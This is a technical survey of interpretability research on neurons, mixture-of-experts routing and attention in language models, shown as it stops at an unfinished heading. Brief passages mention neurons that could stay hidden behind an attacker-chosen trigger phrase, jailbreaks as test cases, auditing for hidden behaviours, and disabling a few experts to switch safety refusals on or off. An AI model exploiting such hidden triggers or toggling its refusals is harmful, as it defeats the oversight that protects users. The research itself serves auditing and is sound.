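In every dense family the share of neurons that the model needed fell as models got larger. In Gemma 3 it went from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed per token rose about twentyfold:

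| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The rise doesn't contradict Cammarata's estimate. A model could need 286,000 neurons on a token and have a short, accurate description for each, but a complete explanation gets longer as the number of neurons grows. Part of the increase may also come from how inneratom-ai set the budget. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so a budget of 2.9% of the loss is stricter for them in absolute terms. It is 0.087 if the loss is 3 and 0.058 if the loss is 2.

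The 7.8% figure for Goodfire's model also excludes the shared expert in each layer, which runs on every token and which Tigges and colleagues left intact. If its neurons are counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together is more efficient and reduces the share needed to stay within the same loss to 12%. That is still sparser than the dense Gemma models, so excluding the shared expert does not fully explain the difference.

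### Small circuits

Earlier work had found that far fewer neurons are enough for a narrow task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), from the research lab Transluce and Stanford University, looked for circuits, small sets of components that account for one behaviour. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has", even though another noun comes between the subject and the verb.

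They replaced every neuron outside a candidate circuit with its average activation over the dataset and measured how much of the preference for the correct verb survived. Let m be the difference between the two verbs' scores. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

[m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every candidate neuron replaced. If the whole model has a difference of 4, the fully ablated model 0 and the circuit 3.8, faithfulness is 95%. They also ablated the circuit itself and left the rest alone, to check that nothing important remained outside it. About 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly. The model has more than 450,000.

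Previous comparisons made neurons look much worse than SAE features, partly because researchers measured the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the output weights had mixed the neurons together. Using the activations before that step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of ranking neurons closed the rest of the gap with SAEs.

That method, called RelP, scores each neuron by treating the attention weights, the normalisation constants and the factor σ(g) in the SiLU gate as fixed numbers for the given input. The neuron's activation is then k · g · u, where k is the frozen value of σ(g), g is the gate value and u is the up value. Multiplying g and u by their gradients would credit each with k · g · u, twice the activation in total, so RelP halves both credits. At g = u = 4, where the activation is 15.7, each gets about 7.9. The two values always receive equal credit,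 which keeps the total right but doesn't show how they interact, just as SHAP gives ½ to each factor of a product.

This doesn't undermine the sparsity result, because Arora and colleagues use the linearised model only to choose the neurons and then test the circuit in the original model, where all the products operate normally. The choice of data matters more, because replacing a neuron with its average has little effect if the neuron hardly varies in the dataset. In the friendly-remark example, y = c · s, if every text is sincere, then c is always +1 and replacing it with its average changes nothing. A circuit that contains only s is then perfectly faithful, although it omits the feature that can reverse the effect of s. Much stays constant across sentences built from four templates, so the circuit can omit any neuron that opens the same gate in every sentence.

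The estimates of 200 and 286,000 neurons are compatible because they are for different tasks and conditions. Distinguishing "have" from "has" in sentences of a known form takes 200 neurons when everything else stays at its average, while predicting whatever comes next in ordinary text takes 286,000 in a larger model with everything else at zero. Arora and colleagues also traced a task with an intermediate step, finding the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small sets of neurons encoded steps such as the move from city to state, and steering those neurons changed the answer. This is better evidence for treating neurons as units, since the researchers could predict the result of changing a step.

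### Modes and descriptions

A neuron can be necessary and still be hard to describe. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron mainly by what it does within circuits and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary. For a given activation, they trace which earlier neurons drive the neuron and which later neurons use its output. They then cluster these small circuits, and each cluster is a mode. Two texts about unrelated subjects belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same part in both.

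Most neurons have a single mode or one mode that has nearly all the causal effect, and the rest have a few. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Both modes use the same output vector, so they differ in where the activation comes from and what later layers do with it. The label "Colorado" would be right nearly all the time, but it would give an auditor interested in tornadoes no reason to look at the neuron.

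AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each in ordinary language. A separate judge model that received only the description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random passages with 95% accuracy.

A description of a gated neuron can omit one of the neuron's conditions and still score almost perfectly when tested on telling activating passages from random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only when a passage contains both A and B, each of which occurs independently in 1% of passages. A description that mentions only A identifies every activating passage and is wrong about roughly 1% of random passages, those that contain A without B. Its accuracy on an equal mix of activating and random passages is therefore about 99.5%, even though the neuron fires on only 1% of passages that contain A. A harder test would use passages that contain A and differ only in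 whether they contain B.

Rare activations cause a second difficulty. If a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000 and the judge errs 5% of the time whether or not the neuron fires, it will flag about 50 silent passages for every one in which the neuron fires. Only about 2% of its flags would then be correct, despite the same 95% accuracy.

Tigges and colleagues' other tests are harder to pass with a partial description. In one, the judge uses the description to simulate the neuron's activation token by token where the neuron is strongly active. The simulated values recovered 73% of the recoverable increase in loss caused by ablating the neuron. For instance, if ablation raised the loss on some text by 0.10 and at most 0.08 of that was recoverable, the simulation would recover about 0.058. To do well on this test, the simulation must get the activation strengths roughly right as well as the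 subject, and errors are weighted by their effect on the model.

In another test, a model used the descriptions to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A product is large only if both readings are large, so the new text must have produced both, whether or not the description named them separately. The test doesn't show when the neuron would stay inactive.

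These results concern strong activations. Tigges and colleagues find that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Descriptions also work best in these ranges, and are least precise for the 94% of activations in between, which contribute little on average.

### Describing a neuron by what it adds

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) ask what a neuron contributes rather than what makes it fire. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron in layer 28 is active on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the Gospel of John. It raises the score of *John* in both cases, though the inputs seem unrelated when listed on their own. An existing automated description of when the neuron activates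 doesn't mention John.

When this neuron's gate is open, its activation is always negative, so it adds the reverse of its output vector, and that reverse favours *John*. Its positive activations must come from two negative readings, so they are weak and push slightly against *John*. A researcher who looked up the output vector without checking the signs would get the neuron's main function backwards.

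To translate an output vector into words, Shone and Dunlap use the J-lens (short for Jacobian lens), which a 2026 paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread introduced. The usual dot product with each token's learned vector ignores the layers in between, whereas the J-lens first estimates what they do. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes the measurement: nudge the residual stream at layer ℓ, record how the final layer moves in response, and average over many positions and prompts. The result is a matrix Jₗ, and the score of token k for a neuron with output vector o is approximately

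pₖ · (Jₗ o),

where pₖ is the token's learned vector. A high score means that a push along o typically ends up favouring that token.

With this reading, Shone and Dunlap find that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact, so a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be interpretable.

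The 1% isn't directly comparable with Cammarata's 90%, because it is a share of cases and concerns what a neuron contributes at one moment, whereas the 90% is a share of poles and concerns all the contexts in which each pole is strongly active. The John neuron clearly meets Shone and Dunlap's standard, but whether it has one function or two by Cammarata's standard depends on whether one counts its effect, "add *John*", or the two subjects that trigger it. If the 1% rate held for the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs per token, about 2,900 of them would still be adding two unrelated concepts.

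The J-lens also averages over contexts, which can hide a multiplicative interaction. Suppose a later layer computes y = c · s. A small change in s changes y by c times that amount, so the J-lens records the average of c. If c is +1 and −1 equally often, it records zero. If c is +1 in 90% of contexts and −1 in the rest, it records 0.8, and the conclusion "s raises y" is wrong in one context out of ten. The lens therefore gives a neuron's average effect on the rest of the network, but can't show that a later layer sometimes reverses that effect.

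Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, come close to analysing different contexts separately. Some positions contribute very noisy gradients to the average, so their improved version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into clusters, fits a matrix to each, and combines the matrices using learned weights. In practice, these weights mainly discard the clusters that give poor readings. The combined lens shows the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably, but it is still one linear map per layer. Keeping the maps separate might have shown where the same direction has different effects. A further limit is that the lens accounts for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity, according to the original J-lens work, which Viswanath quotes in a forum comment. In experiments on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Viswanath found that the remainder can also have causal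 effects.

### Splitting by sign or mode

Splitting a neuron into poles solves part of the problem. Suppose a neuron's gate is active when a remark uses kind words, and its up value is positive when the speaker is sincere and negative when the speaker is sarcastic. The neuron then adds its output vector when the remark is "kind and sincere" and subtracts it when the remark is "kind and sarcastic". Each of these two poles has a fixed output direction and a short description. Together, the descriptions capture everything about the interaction except its exact strength, including how tone reverses the effect of kind words.

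The strength still depends on context. Raising g from 2 to 4 raises the activation by 2.2 when u is 1 and by 8.7 when u is 4, and lowers it by 2.2 when u is −1. Splitting by sign separates the last case from the first two but groups those two as one feature. The positive pole also includes double negatives, which occur when the gate is closed and u is negative. The two poles therefore divide activations more coarsely than the four sign combinations do, and a double negative can mean the opposite of the pole's label, as it did for the *again* neuron.

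Modes go further, because they separate cases in which the activation is the same but its use differs. They explain the context dependence, rather than rename it, only if their descriptions state when each mode applies. A condition such as "when the text is about storms" lets a researcher predict the neuron's role in a new text. Without one, a mode found by clustering circuits after the fact only records that the role varied. The tests on random text can't show whether a description includes the condition, since it can do well on them either way. The simulation test is better evidence, and the 73% result suggests that the descriptions capture much, but not all, of what determines strong activations.

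Neurons do well here because the multiplication in a gated MLP happens inside each neuron, between two values computed from the same input vector, and the layer then adds up the neurons' outputs. A description of the whole neuron can therefore include the product, which a transcoder can only approximate. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector", since it adds a fixed vector in an amount that depends on the context. They also report that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours. Descriptions of individual neurons still leave out interactions between neurons in different layers and interactions that pass through attention.

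In a mixture of experts, a neuron's description can also leave out context that the router handles. *The Expert Strikes Back* found that neurons in experts are less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, and that the difference grows as routing gets sparser. inneratom-ai found that an expert's neurons look unusually selective, but only when measured on the tokens routed to that expert. When the team sorted the tokens of two such models with k-means, a standard clustering method, the neurons were nearly as selective as under the router's own sorting. Much of the neurons' apparent cleanness in those models came from sorting the inputs first. A description such as "fires on legal terms" would then be true only of tokens that reach the expert, and a complete account would also need to say which tokens the router sends there. The team hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice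 of expert depends much less on the token's identity. Cammarata reports that dense and mixture-of-experts models look about equally clean, which would be surprising if sorting explained everything.

The choice of text limits all of these results. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) argues that a theory of neurons should make predictions in unfamiliar situations, and that its explanations should provide more than one could learn by reading the prompt. The proposed tests include patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, glitch tokens (rare tokens that cause erratic behaviour), system prompts and jailbreaks. These tests are particularly useful for studying gating. A corpus of 10 billion tokens contains about 10,000 instances of a condition that occurs once in a million tokens, which is enough for someone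 searching for it to find it. But the corpus may not contain a phrase that an attacker chose because nobody else would write it, and a neuron whose gate opens only for that phrase would look inactive throughout the corpus.

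## Routing observed in released mixture-of-experts models

Interpreting the neurons inside an expert depends on knowing how the router sorts tokens. *RouterInterp* recounts that the developers of Mixtral, an open MoE model, looked for experts that specialise in subjects such as medicine or code, and saw no obvious link between a text's topic and the choice of expert. Several groups have since looked for patterns in the directions that routers read, the sequence of experts that process a token, and the neurons inside each expert.

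### The part of the stream that a router can read

Because a router's scores are linear, s = R x with one row of R per expert, they ignore any part of the stream that is perpendicular to all the rows. Ye and colleagues use this to split the stream vector exactly into two perpendicular parts. They project x onto the space spanned by the rows, which gives the visible part, and call the remainder the blind part:

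x = x_vis + x_blind, with R x_blind = 0, so R x = R x_vis.

Suppose the stream has three coordinates, and two experts have the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). For x = (3, 2, 7), the visible part is (3, 2, 0) and the blind part is (0, 0, 7). The experts' scores are 3 and 2, and changing the 7 does not affect them. In a real model the rows do not line up with the coordinates, so Ye and colleagues find the visible and blind spaces with the singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, which they can do without training data.

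Each router can see only a small share of the residual stream's dimensions. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 2,048 dimensions and 128 experts per layer, so at least 93.75% of the dimensions are invisible to any one router. In gpt-oss-20b, which has 2,880 dimensions and 32 experts per layer, the share is about 99%.

(The rescaling of the stream before each layer does depend on both parts. In a router without bias terms, however, it multiplies all the scores by the same number, which can change the experts' weights but not their ranking.)

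The blind part does not affect which experts the router chooses. The chosen experts process the whole vector, however, so the blind part affects their output and, through it, later routers' choices.

Ye and colleagues trained probes on each part to predict the highest-scoring expert, using about two million tokens of web text and six MoE models with 7 to 106 billion parameters:

| Input to the probe | Expert at this layer | Expert at the next layer |
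|---|---|---|
| Visible part | about 99% | about 35% |
| Blind part | about 67% | about 65% to 75% |

The 99% figure is a check on the method, because the visible part contains everything the router uses. The 67% figure reflects only a correlation between the two parts, which arises because both come from the same text. Changing the blind part could not change that layer's choice.

Ye and colleagues interpret the right-hand column as a hand-off in which the visible part is a control signal that the model rewrites at every layer, the blind part is content that accumulates, and the experts turn that content into the next control signal. But geometry alone would produce some of this pattern. If the next router read 128 random directions, about 94% of their squared length would lie in the current router's blind part, because that part is so much larger. A probe on the blind part would then do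 better than one on the visible part even if the experts did nothing to prepare the next routing choice.

The same applies to their comparison of successive layers, in which the blind parts have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 to 0.90 and the visible parts are much less alike. Each visible part is a projection onto a different router's rows, so if two successive routers read perpendicular directions, the visible parts would have zero similarity even if the stream did not change at all. The results are good evidence that successive routers read different directions. Testing for a hand-off would require changing the blind part at one layer and observing which experts the next router picks.

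They also probed for language, token identity and position in the text, and found all three mainly in the blind part. Its size could explain this too, but the difference was largest in the middle layers and smaller near both ends of the network, even though the number of visible dimensions is the same throughout. Consistent with this pattern, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared translations of the same passages in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* and found that routing depends on the language in early and late layers but is similar across languages in the middle.

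A single routing choice seems to be coarse. Routers tend to put their largest weights on the coordinates of the residual stream that have the largest values, with a correlation of about 0.6. A probe that used only the top 2% of coordinates by average size predicted the highest-scoring expert roughly 30% to 80% of the time, depending on the model and layer, compared with 1% to 6% for a probe that used a random 2%.

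### Tokens that share an expert path

If successive routers read different directions, the sequence of experts a token is routed to can indicate a narrow subject even when each expert covers several. Suppose an expert in one layer receives tokens about injuries and electronic components, and an expert in the next layer receives tokens about injuries and cooking. A token routed to both is probably about an injury.

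Ye and colleagues define a token's expert path as the sequence of its highest-scoring experts over a run of layers. They plotted the paths of 500 colons through all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The colons marked types in Python code, introduced lists, or separated hours from minutes. Although the token was always the same, the paths formed visibly different bundles for the three uses.

That doesn't show exactly what the routers respond to. Colons that mark types always appear in code, for example, so their paths might reflect code in general rather than type annotations. Language models also wrote the example texts, which probably made each group more uniform than natural text would be.

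In a larger test without preselected categories, Ye and colleagues ran about ten million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish through gpt-oss-20b and grouped the tokens that took exactly the same path through layers 8 to 16. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish word for fat and the Chinese term for blood lipids. A group of brand names included Adidas, McDonald and the Chinese name of Lenovo.

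To find out where this order comes from, they clustered the visible parts, the blind parts and the whole vectors separately. They used 32 clusters per layer, to match the number of experts, and grouped tokens that fell into the same clusters in all nine layers. Automated scoring rated at least 95% of the sampled groups as interpretable in all three cases. Groups based on the blind part mostly repeated one token, with an average of 1.1 distinct tokens in a sample of ten. The average was 1.4 for the whole vector and 4.3 for the visible part, which grouped different words with related meanings.

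Ye and colleagues conclude that individual experts are polysemantic and expert paths are monosemantic. Coherence alone did not distinguish paths from the other groupings, so the evidence for paths is the variety of words within a group. Requiring tokens to match in nine layers is so strict that almost any way of sorting them would produce narrow groups.

With 32 experts in each of nine layers, there are about 35 trillion possible paths, so a sample of ten million tokens can't contain most of them. An uncommon path may have only one or two tokens in the sample, too few to interpret. A path also leaves out some of the computation, because gpt-oss-20b runs four experts per token in each layer and the path includes only the one with the highest score.

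### Many small subjects per expert

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde tried to explain individual experts. They propose the superposed specialisation hypothesis, that each expert specialises in a collection of narrow, largely unrelated subjects rather than one broad, coherent domain.

There are two reasons to expect a single expert to handle unrelated subjects. First, subjects that seldom occur together can share an expert with little interference, much as unrelated features can share a neuron. Second, a load-balancing penalty in training spreads tokens evenly over the experts. A document tends to stay on one subject, so if a batch contains few documents, the penalty pushes tokens on the same subject towards different experts.

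The share of tokens each expert processes also suggests that experts should be broad. Gpt-oss-20b sends each token to 4 of 32 experts, and OLMoE-1B-7B sends each to 8 of 64. With balanced routing, each expert in either model processes one token in eight, far more than a narrow subject could supply.

SAEs suit this problem unusually well, because routing is a linear reading. Suppose expert i is competing with expert j for the last available place, and their router rows are wᵢ and wⱼ. Expert i gets the place if (wᵢ − wⱼ) · x is positive. If an SAE rebuilds the router's input as c + Σ z_f d_f, then

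(wᵢ − wⱼ) · x ≈ (wᵢ − wⱼ) · c + Σ z_f · [(wᵢ − wⱼ) · d_f], where the sum is over the active features f.

The number in square brackets is fixed, so each feature has a constant effect on the competition as long as the rival stays the same. Multiplication undermines this assumption elsewhere in the network, but here the effect becomes context-dependent only once the selected expert runs. In practice, Lasy and colleagues used SAEs trained on the stream just before the layer's attention module, so attention comes between the features and the router. They estimated each feature's effect from gradients.

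They then trained one linear classifier per expert to predict, from the active SAE features, whether the router would select it. They scored the classifiers with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted selections that were correct) with recall (the share of actual selections that the classifier found), and averaged over experts. The table gives scores for one middle-to-late layer in each model:

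| Information used | OLMoE-1B-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Current token | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Current and previous token | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Largest coordinates of the stream | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Largest principal components | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| SAE features | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Token identity alone predicts routing poorly in gpt-oss-20b, which is consistent with the finding that token identity is mostly in the blind part. Routing also depends on many features at once. In the same layer, the classifier scored 0.19 when it was given only one active feature per token, 0.27 with eight, 0.63 with 32 and 0.73 with all 128. However, in layer 16, where the SAE's reconstruction is worst, SAE features scored 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the largest coordinates.

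To test whether each expert had a coherent domain, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 features that best predicted the expert's selection and sorted their descriptions into about 50 clusters. If an expert had a single subject, all its features would fall into one cluster, while unrelated features would fall into about 16.6. Experts' features fell into an average of 10.8 clusters in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, so they were more alike than a random collection but far from a single subject. One expert in gpt-oss-20b was selected for words for bruises and blisters, names of electronic components such as "diode", the endings of brand names, and punctuation in code.

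To turn a list of features into an explanation that a person can use, RouterInterp gives a language model texts in which one of 45 features is active, some where the router selected the expert and some where it didn't. It prompts the model to describe when the router selects that expert. A separate model uses the description to predict which new passages contain a token routed to the expert, as 15% of them do. The average F1 was 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE, compared with 0.30 and 0.34 for lists of the tokens that most often accompany an expert. Always answering yes would score 0.26.

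These descriptions are better than earlier ones but far from complete. In one version of the test on gpt-oss-20b, precision was 0.47 and recall 0.64. Out of 100 passages, the judge should find 15. It would flag about 20, ten of them correctly, and miss five of the 15.

### Neurons inside the experts

The evidence for neurons looks quite different. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee tested how many neurons a linear probe needs to detect a concept, using 12 models and 58 concepts from grammar, code, LaTeX and ordinary text. For each concept, they ranked the neurons in an expert, or in a dense MLP, by the difference in average activation with and without the concept, then trained a probe on only the top k neurons, with k from 1 to 64.

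If a concept is spread over many neurons, a probe on one neuron does badly, and probes improve as the number of neurons they use, k, grows. The dense models showed this pattern. In the MoE models, a probe on one neuron was often nearly as good as a probe on 64, and the gap between the two kinds of model was largest at k = 1. This result is consistent with Chaudhari and colleagues' earlier finding of less superposition in toy MoEs than in toy dense models.

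Comparing two MoE models shows the effect of sparser routing. Mixtral, which runs 25% of its experts on each token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%. Size doesn't seem to explain the difference between MoE and dense models, since OLMoE-1B-7B did better than the dense OLMo-7B and both have about 7 billion parameters. OLMoE-1B-7B uses about 1 billion of them per token, while OLMo-7B uses them all.

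The method favours MoEs in some ways, though. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues reported the best layer of a dense model but the best expert in any layer of an MoE. OLMoE has 1,024 experts with about a million neurons in total, three times as many neurons as OLMo-7B, which gives more chances of a good match. Each expert's probe also used only the tokens routed to that expert, or about 625 of the initial 5,000 in OLMoE and 313 in Qwen3-30B-A3B if routing is even. If they used the same test scores to choose the best expert and to report its performance, sparser routing raises the reported scores because there are more experts to choose from, each tested on fewer tokens.

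Filtering by expert can also unbalance a dataset that began with equal numbers of examples with and without the concept. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert contain the concept, a probe that always answers yes has an F1 of 0.95. That score would reflect something real about the model, but it would show that the router, rather than the neuron, had detected the concept. This is a serious possibility because inneratom-ai found that much of the selectivity of experts' neurons comes from sorting the tokens first.

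Herbst and colleagues also described whole experts, and their findings seem to contradict RouterInterp. They found that experts are "fine-grained task experts". For instance, one closes brackets in LaTeX and another continues patent documents. A judge model given one-sentence descriptions scored above 0.8 for most experts, but half of its test passages were positive, so always answering yes would score 0.67. The descriptions and positive examples also came from passages in which the expert had an especially large effect on the stream. Lasy and colleagues tried this method on their own test, which uses ordinary routed tokens, and it scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. An expert's strongest outputs may belong to one task even though the router sends it many other kinds of tokens.

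Herbst and colleagues also wrote new prompts to test the descriptions. In "the elephant in the room", for example, an expert that completes idioms should run on the second "the" and raise the score of "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight largest contributors in its layer to the target word's score. This is a weak criterion, because OLMoE runs only eight experts per token and the other 56 contribute nothing. On prompts written for other experts, the expert was absent from the top eight about 80% of the time, compared with 87.5% for an expert chosen at random. The cases in which the expert was the single largest contributor are more informative.

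### What an expert receives and what it contributes

Receiving a token and having much effect on it are different things, because a selected expert can have a low weight or a small output. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, measured contributions directly. They trained SAEs on the output of three MoE layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Since that output is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, the activation of feature i splits exactly:

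zᵢ = bᵢ + Σₑ rₑ(x) · [Eᵢ · FFNₑ(x)],

where Eᵢ is the row of the encoder for that feature and the sum runs over the selected experts.

In layer 30, the highest router weight averaged 23%, but the expert that contributed most to an active feature supplied 51% of the positive contributions to it. An expert dominated a feature if it accounted for at least a fifth of the contribution, and 85% of features were dominated by one or two experts. Some experts had a clear subject. Java was the subject of 87% of the features dominated by one expert, compared with 2% of those dominated by other experts. Other experts were mixed, including one that covered both algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness.

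Lasy and colleagues found that most experts in gpt-oss-20b receive scientific papers, code and other kinds of text in close to the proportions found in the corpus. The two results come from different models, but both could be true of the same model. A Java expert could run on many tokens unrelated to Java and contribute little to them.

The disagreement about whether MoEs are monosemantic is partly about the unit of analysis. Each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 768 neurons, so even if each neuron responded to only one thing, the expert would still serve hundreds of different purposes. A path through several experts can be narrow, because it combines their conditions. RouterInterp and Herbst and colleagues both describe whole experts, so the unit doesn't explain their disagreement. They differ because RouterInterp judges an expert by everything the router sends it, while Herbst and colleagues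 judge it by its largest effects.

The best unit depends on the purpose. Predicting whether an expert will run requires knowing the whole range of tokens it receives, while knowing what the strongest contributors do may be enough to explain a particular output.

### How routers and experts come to match

Why should a router send a token to an expert that can use it? Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, trace this to the way gradients work. The router's score for expert i is wᵢ · x, so the gradient of the language-modelling loss with respect to wᵢ is some number times x. Every gate and up reading inside the expert is also a dot product with x, so the gradients for those weights are multiples of x too. Under plain gradient descent, the weights after training are therefore

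wᵢ = wᵢ⁰ + Σₜ αₜ xₜ and v = v⁰ + Σₜ βₜ xₜ,

where v is any gate or up vector in the expert, the superscript 0 marks the starting values, and both sums run over the tokens that the router sent to that expert. The numbers αₜ and βₜ differ, so the two vectors need not point the same way, but they are built from the same material. Tokens sent elsewhere contribute to neither.

If the vectors align, a token with a high router score should also strongly activate neurons inside the expert. Ahrac and colleagues confirmed this in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, using the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia titles. The router weight, gate and up value, which are multiplied together in an MoE neuron, therefore tend to have large magnitudes on the same tokens.

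They also tested whether the experts use the direction that selects them. They kept the selection and the weights fixed and removed the component along the router's row from the selected experts' input. In 15 of OLMoE's 16 layers, this raised the loss by 1.6 to 54 times the median increase from removing control directions taken from the same experts' gate and up weights. The experts thus also compute with the visible part of the stream, so an intervention on it can change both which expert runs and what that expert does.

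Load balancing weakens the match because the usual penalty depends on the scores of all the experts, so every token pushes every router row along x, including the rows of experts that never process it. Ahrac and colleagues trained two otherwise identical MoEs with about a billion parameters, one with the penalty and one with a method that adjusts only a separate bias for each expert. The average cosine similarity between router rows was about 0.6 with the penalty and 0.13 to 0.32 without it. A component that all the rows share adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

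They then replaced the learned router with one that is not trained by gradient descent. It keeps a running average of the vectors sent to each expert and sends each token to the experts whose averages are closest in direction to the token's vector, with a bias to balance the load. Perplexity on the training data was 15.40, compared with 15.01 for the learned router. Much of what a router learns is therefore close to sorting by similarity. The replacement did worst on rare tokens and on tokens near the boundary between experts.

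*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same linearity. Tokens with similar stream vectors must get similar scores, so experts will seem to specialise whether or not the division makes sense to people, and often it doesn't. Tokens with very different vectors can still go to the same experts, partly because vectors that differ only in the blind part get identical scores.

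The regions that experts serve also overlap. Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, fitted a 128-dimensional space to the inputs of each expert in six released models. The distance between different experts' spaces was about the same as the variation within a single expert's region. Even so, the spaces of the experts that the router chose for a token typically left less of its vector unexplained than those of alternative sets of experts.

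### Consequences for probes and steering vectors

A linear probe for whether expert i scores higher than expert j needs no training, because its direction, wᵢ − wⱼ, comes from the router's weights. Adding a steering vector v to the router's input changes the scores by exactly R v, so a researcher can check whether steering will change the selection on a given token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a random direction has about a quarter of its length in the row space of a given layer's router matrix, so an arbitrary steering vector will usually shift the scores at least a little.

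A vector in the residual stream can avoid one router more easily than all of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 routers with 128 rows each, and these 6,144 rows are three times the number needed to span the stream's 2,048 dimensions. gpt-oss-20b has only 768 router rows for 2,880 dimensions, so at least 2,112 dimensions are orthogonal to every row. A vector confined to those dimensions could still change later routing indirectly, because attention and the experts can map it into dimensions that affect a router.

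Knowing which expert runs doesn't tell us what it computes. If expert 1 runs, adding a vector v to the layer's input x changes the expert's output by FFN₁(x + v) − FFN₁(x), and expert 2 may respond differently to the same v. This difference doesn't affect a probe trained on the residual stream before the layer, but a steering effect averaged over many texts is also averaged over the experts that ran on them.

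Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, tested how much the choice of expert matters by forcing it. In 32 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, they routed a colon that marked a type in Python along the path through the experts that colons in clock times usually take. They added a constant to the router's score for one expert per layer and did not edit the residual stream, so the experts in the first of these layers received the same input as they would have without the change. The model normally continued with a type such as "int", but on the clock-time path it wrote strings of digits. The share of digits in the output rose from 9% to 79%, compared with 2% on a random path.

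The digits seldom formed a valid time, so the path seems to have promoted numbers in general. Part of the effect was self-reinforcing, since digits make further digits more likely. When Athmaram and colleagues forced the path for only the first four generated tokens, the share was still 60%.

Paths for particular subjects changed the text much less. A path built from Chinese words about religion raised the probability of English religious words to about 0.8%, seven times the level with a random path. The model still wrote much the same text as before, so a researcher who looked only at the text would miss this influence.

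The intervention was stronger than normal routing because the added constant raised the forced expert's weight to about 0.96, while the highest-scoring expert usually has a weight of about 0.42. When Athmaram and colleagues set the weight to 0.42 before rescaling, the religion experts still more than tripled the probability of religious words, and random experts did not raise it. The effect disappeared at a weight of 0.125, an equal share among eight experts.

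Forcing a model to use an expert shows what that expert can do, but the model may not depend on it in ordinary use. Athmaram and colleagues removed one expert that the router had chosen on its own at one layer, and predictions about religion or time suffered no more than when they removed a comparable expert. They did not try removing a whole path, and other experts may have compensated for the missing one. However, RouterInterp cites work by Fayyaz and colleagues in which disabling a few experts reliably turned a model's safety refusals on or off.

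## Interventions on attention scores

Attention heads also make selections, but among earlier positions rather than experts. Attribution graphs freeze these selections, so they show how information moves from one position to another but not why the head moved it.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) froze attention in *Circuit Tracing* so that the resulting graph would be linear. In a linear graph, one feature's contribution to another has a single value, which it would not have if the two features multiplied each other.

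### What a frozen pattern omits

A head's output at position t is Σₛ A(t, s) · O V xₛ, where A(t, s) is the attention weight on position s. If a small change to the features shifts both the weights and the vectors, the output changes by approximately

Σₛ A(t, s) · O V δxₛ + Σₛ δA(t, s) · O V xₛ.

A frozen graph keeps the first sum and drops the second. Suppose a head attends to two positions with scores of 2.2 and 0, which give attention weights of 0.90 and 0.10. One feature adds 4.4 to the first score but has no effect on the vector that the head copies. Removing that feature lowers the first score to −2.2 and swaps the weights. The head then copies mostly from the other position, whereas the frozen graph predicts no change.

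Ameisen and colleagues describe two prompts on which this made their graphs "essentially useless". Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph traces that answer to the earlier token "Sally". The other prompt is a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, and its graph traces the answer B to the letter B and the tokens just after it. Neither graph shows why the model picked that name or that letter over the others.

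### Multiplying out the score

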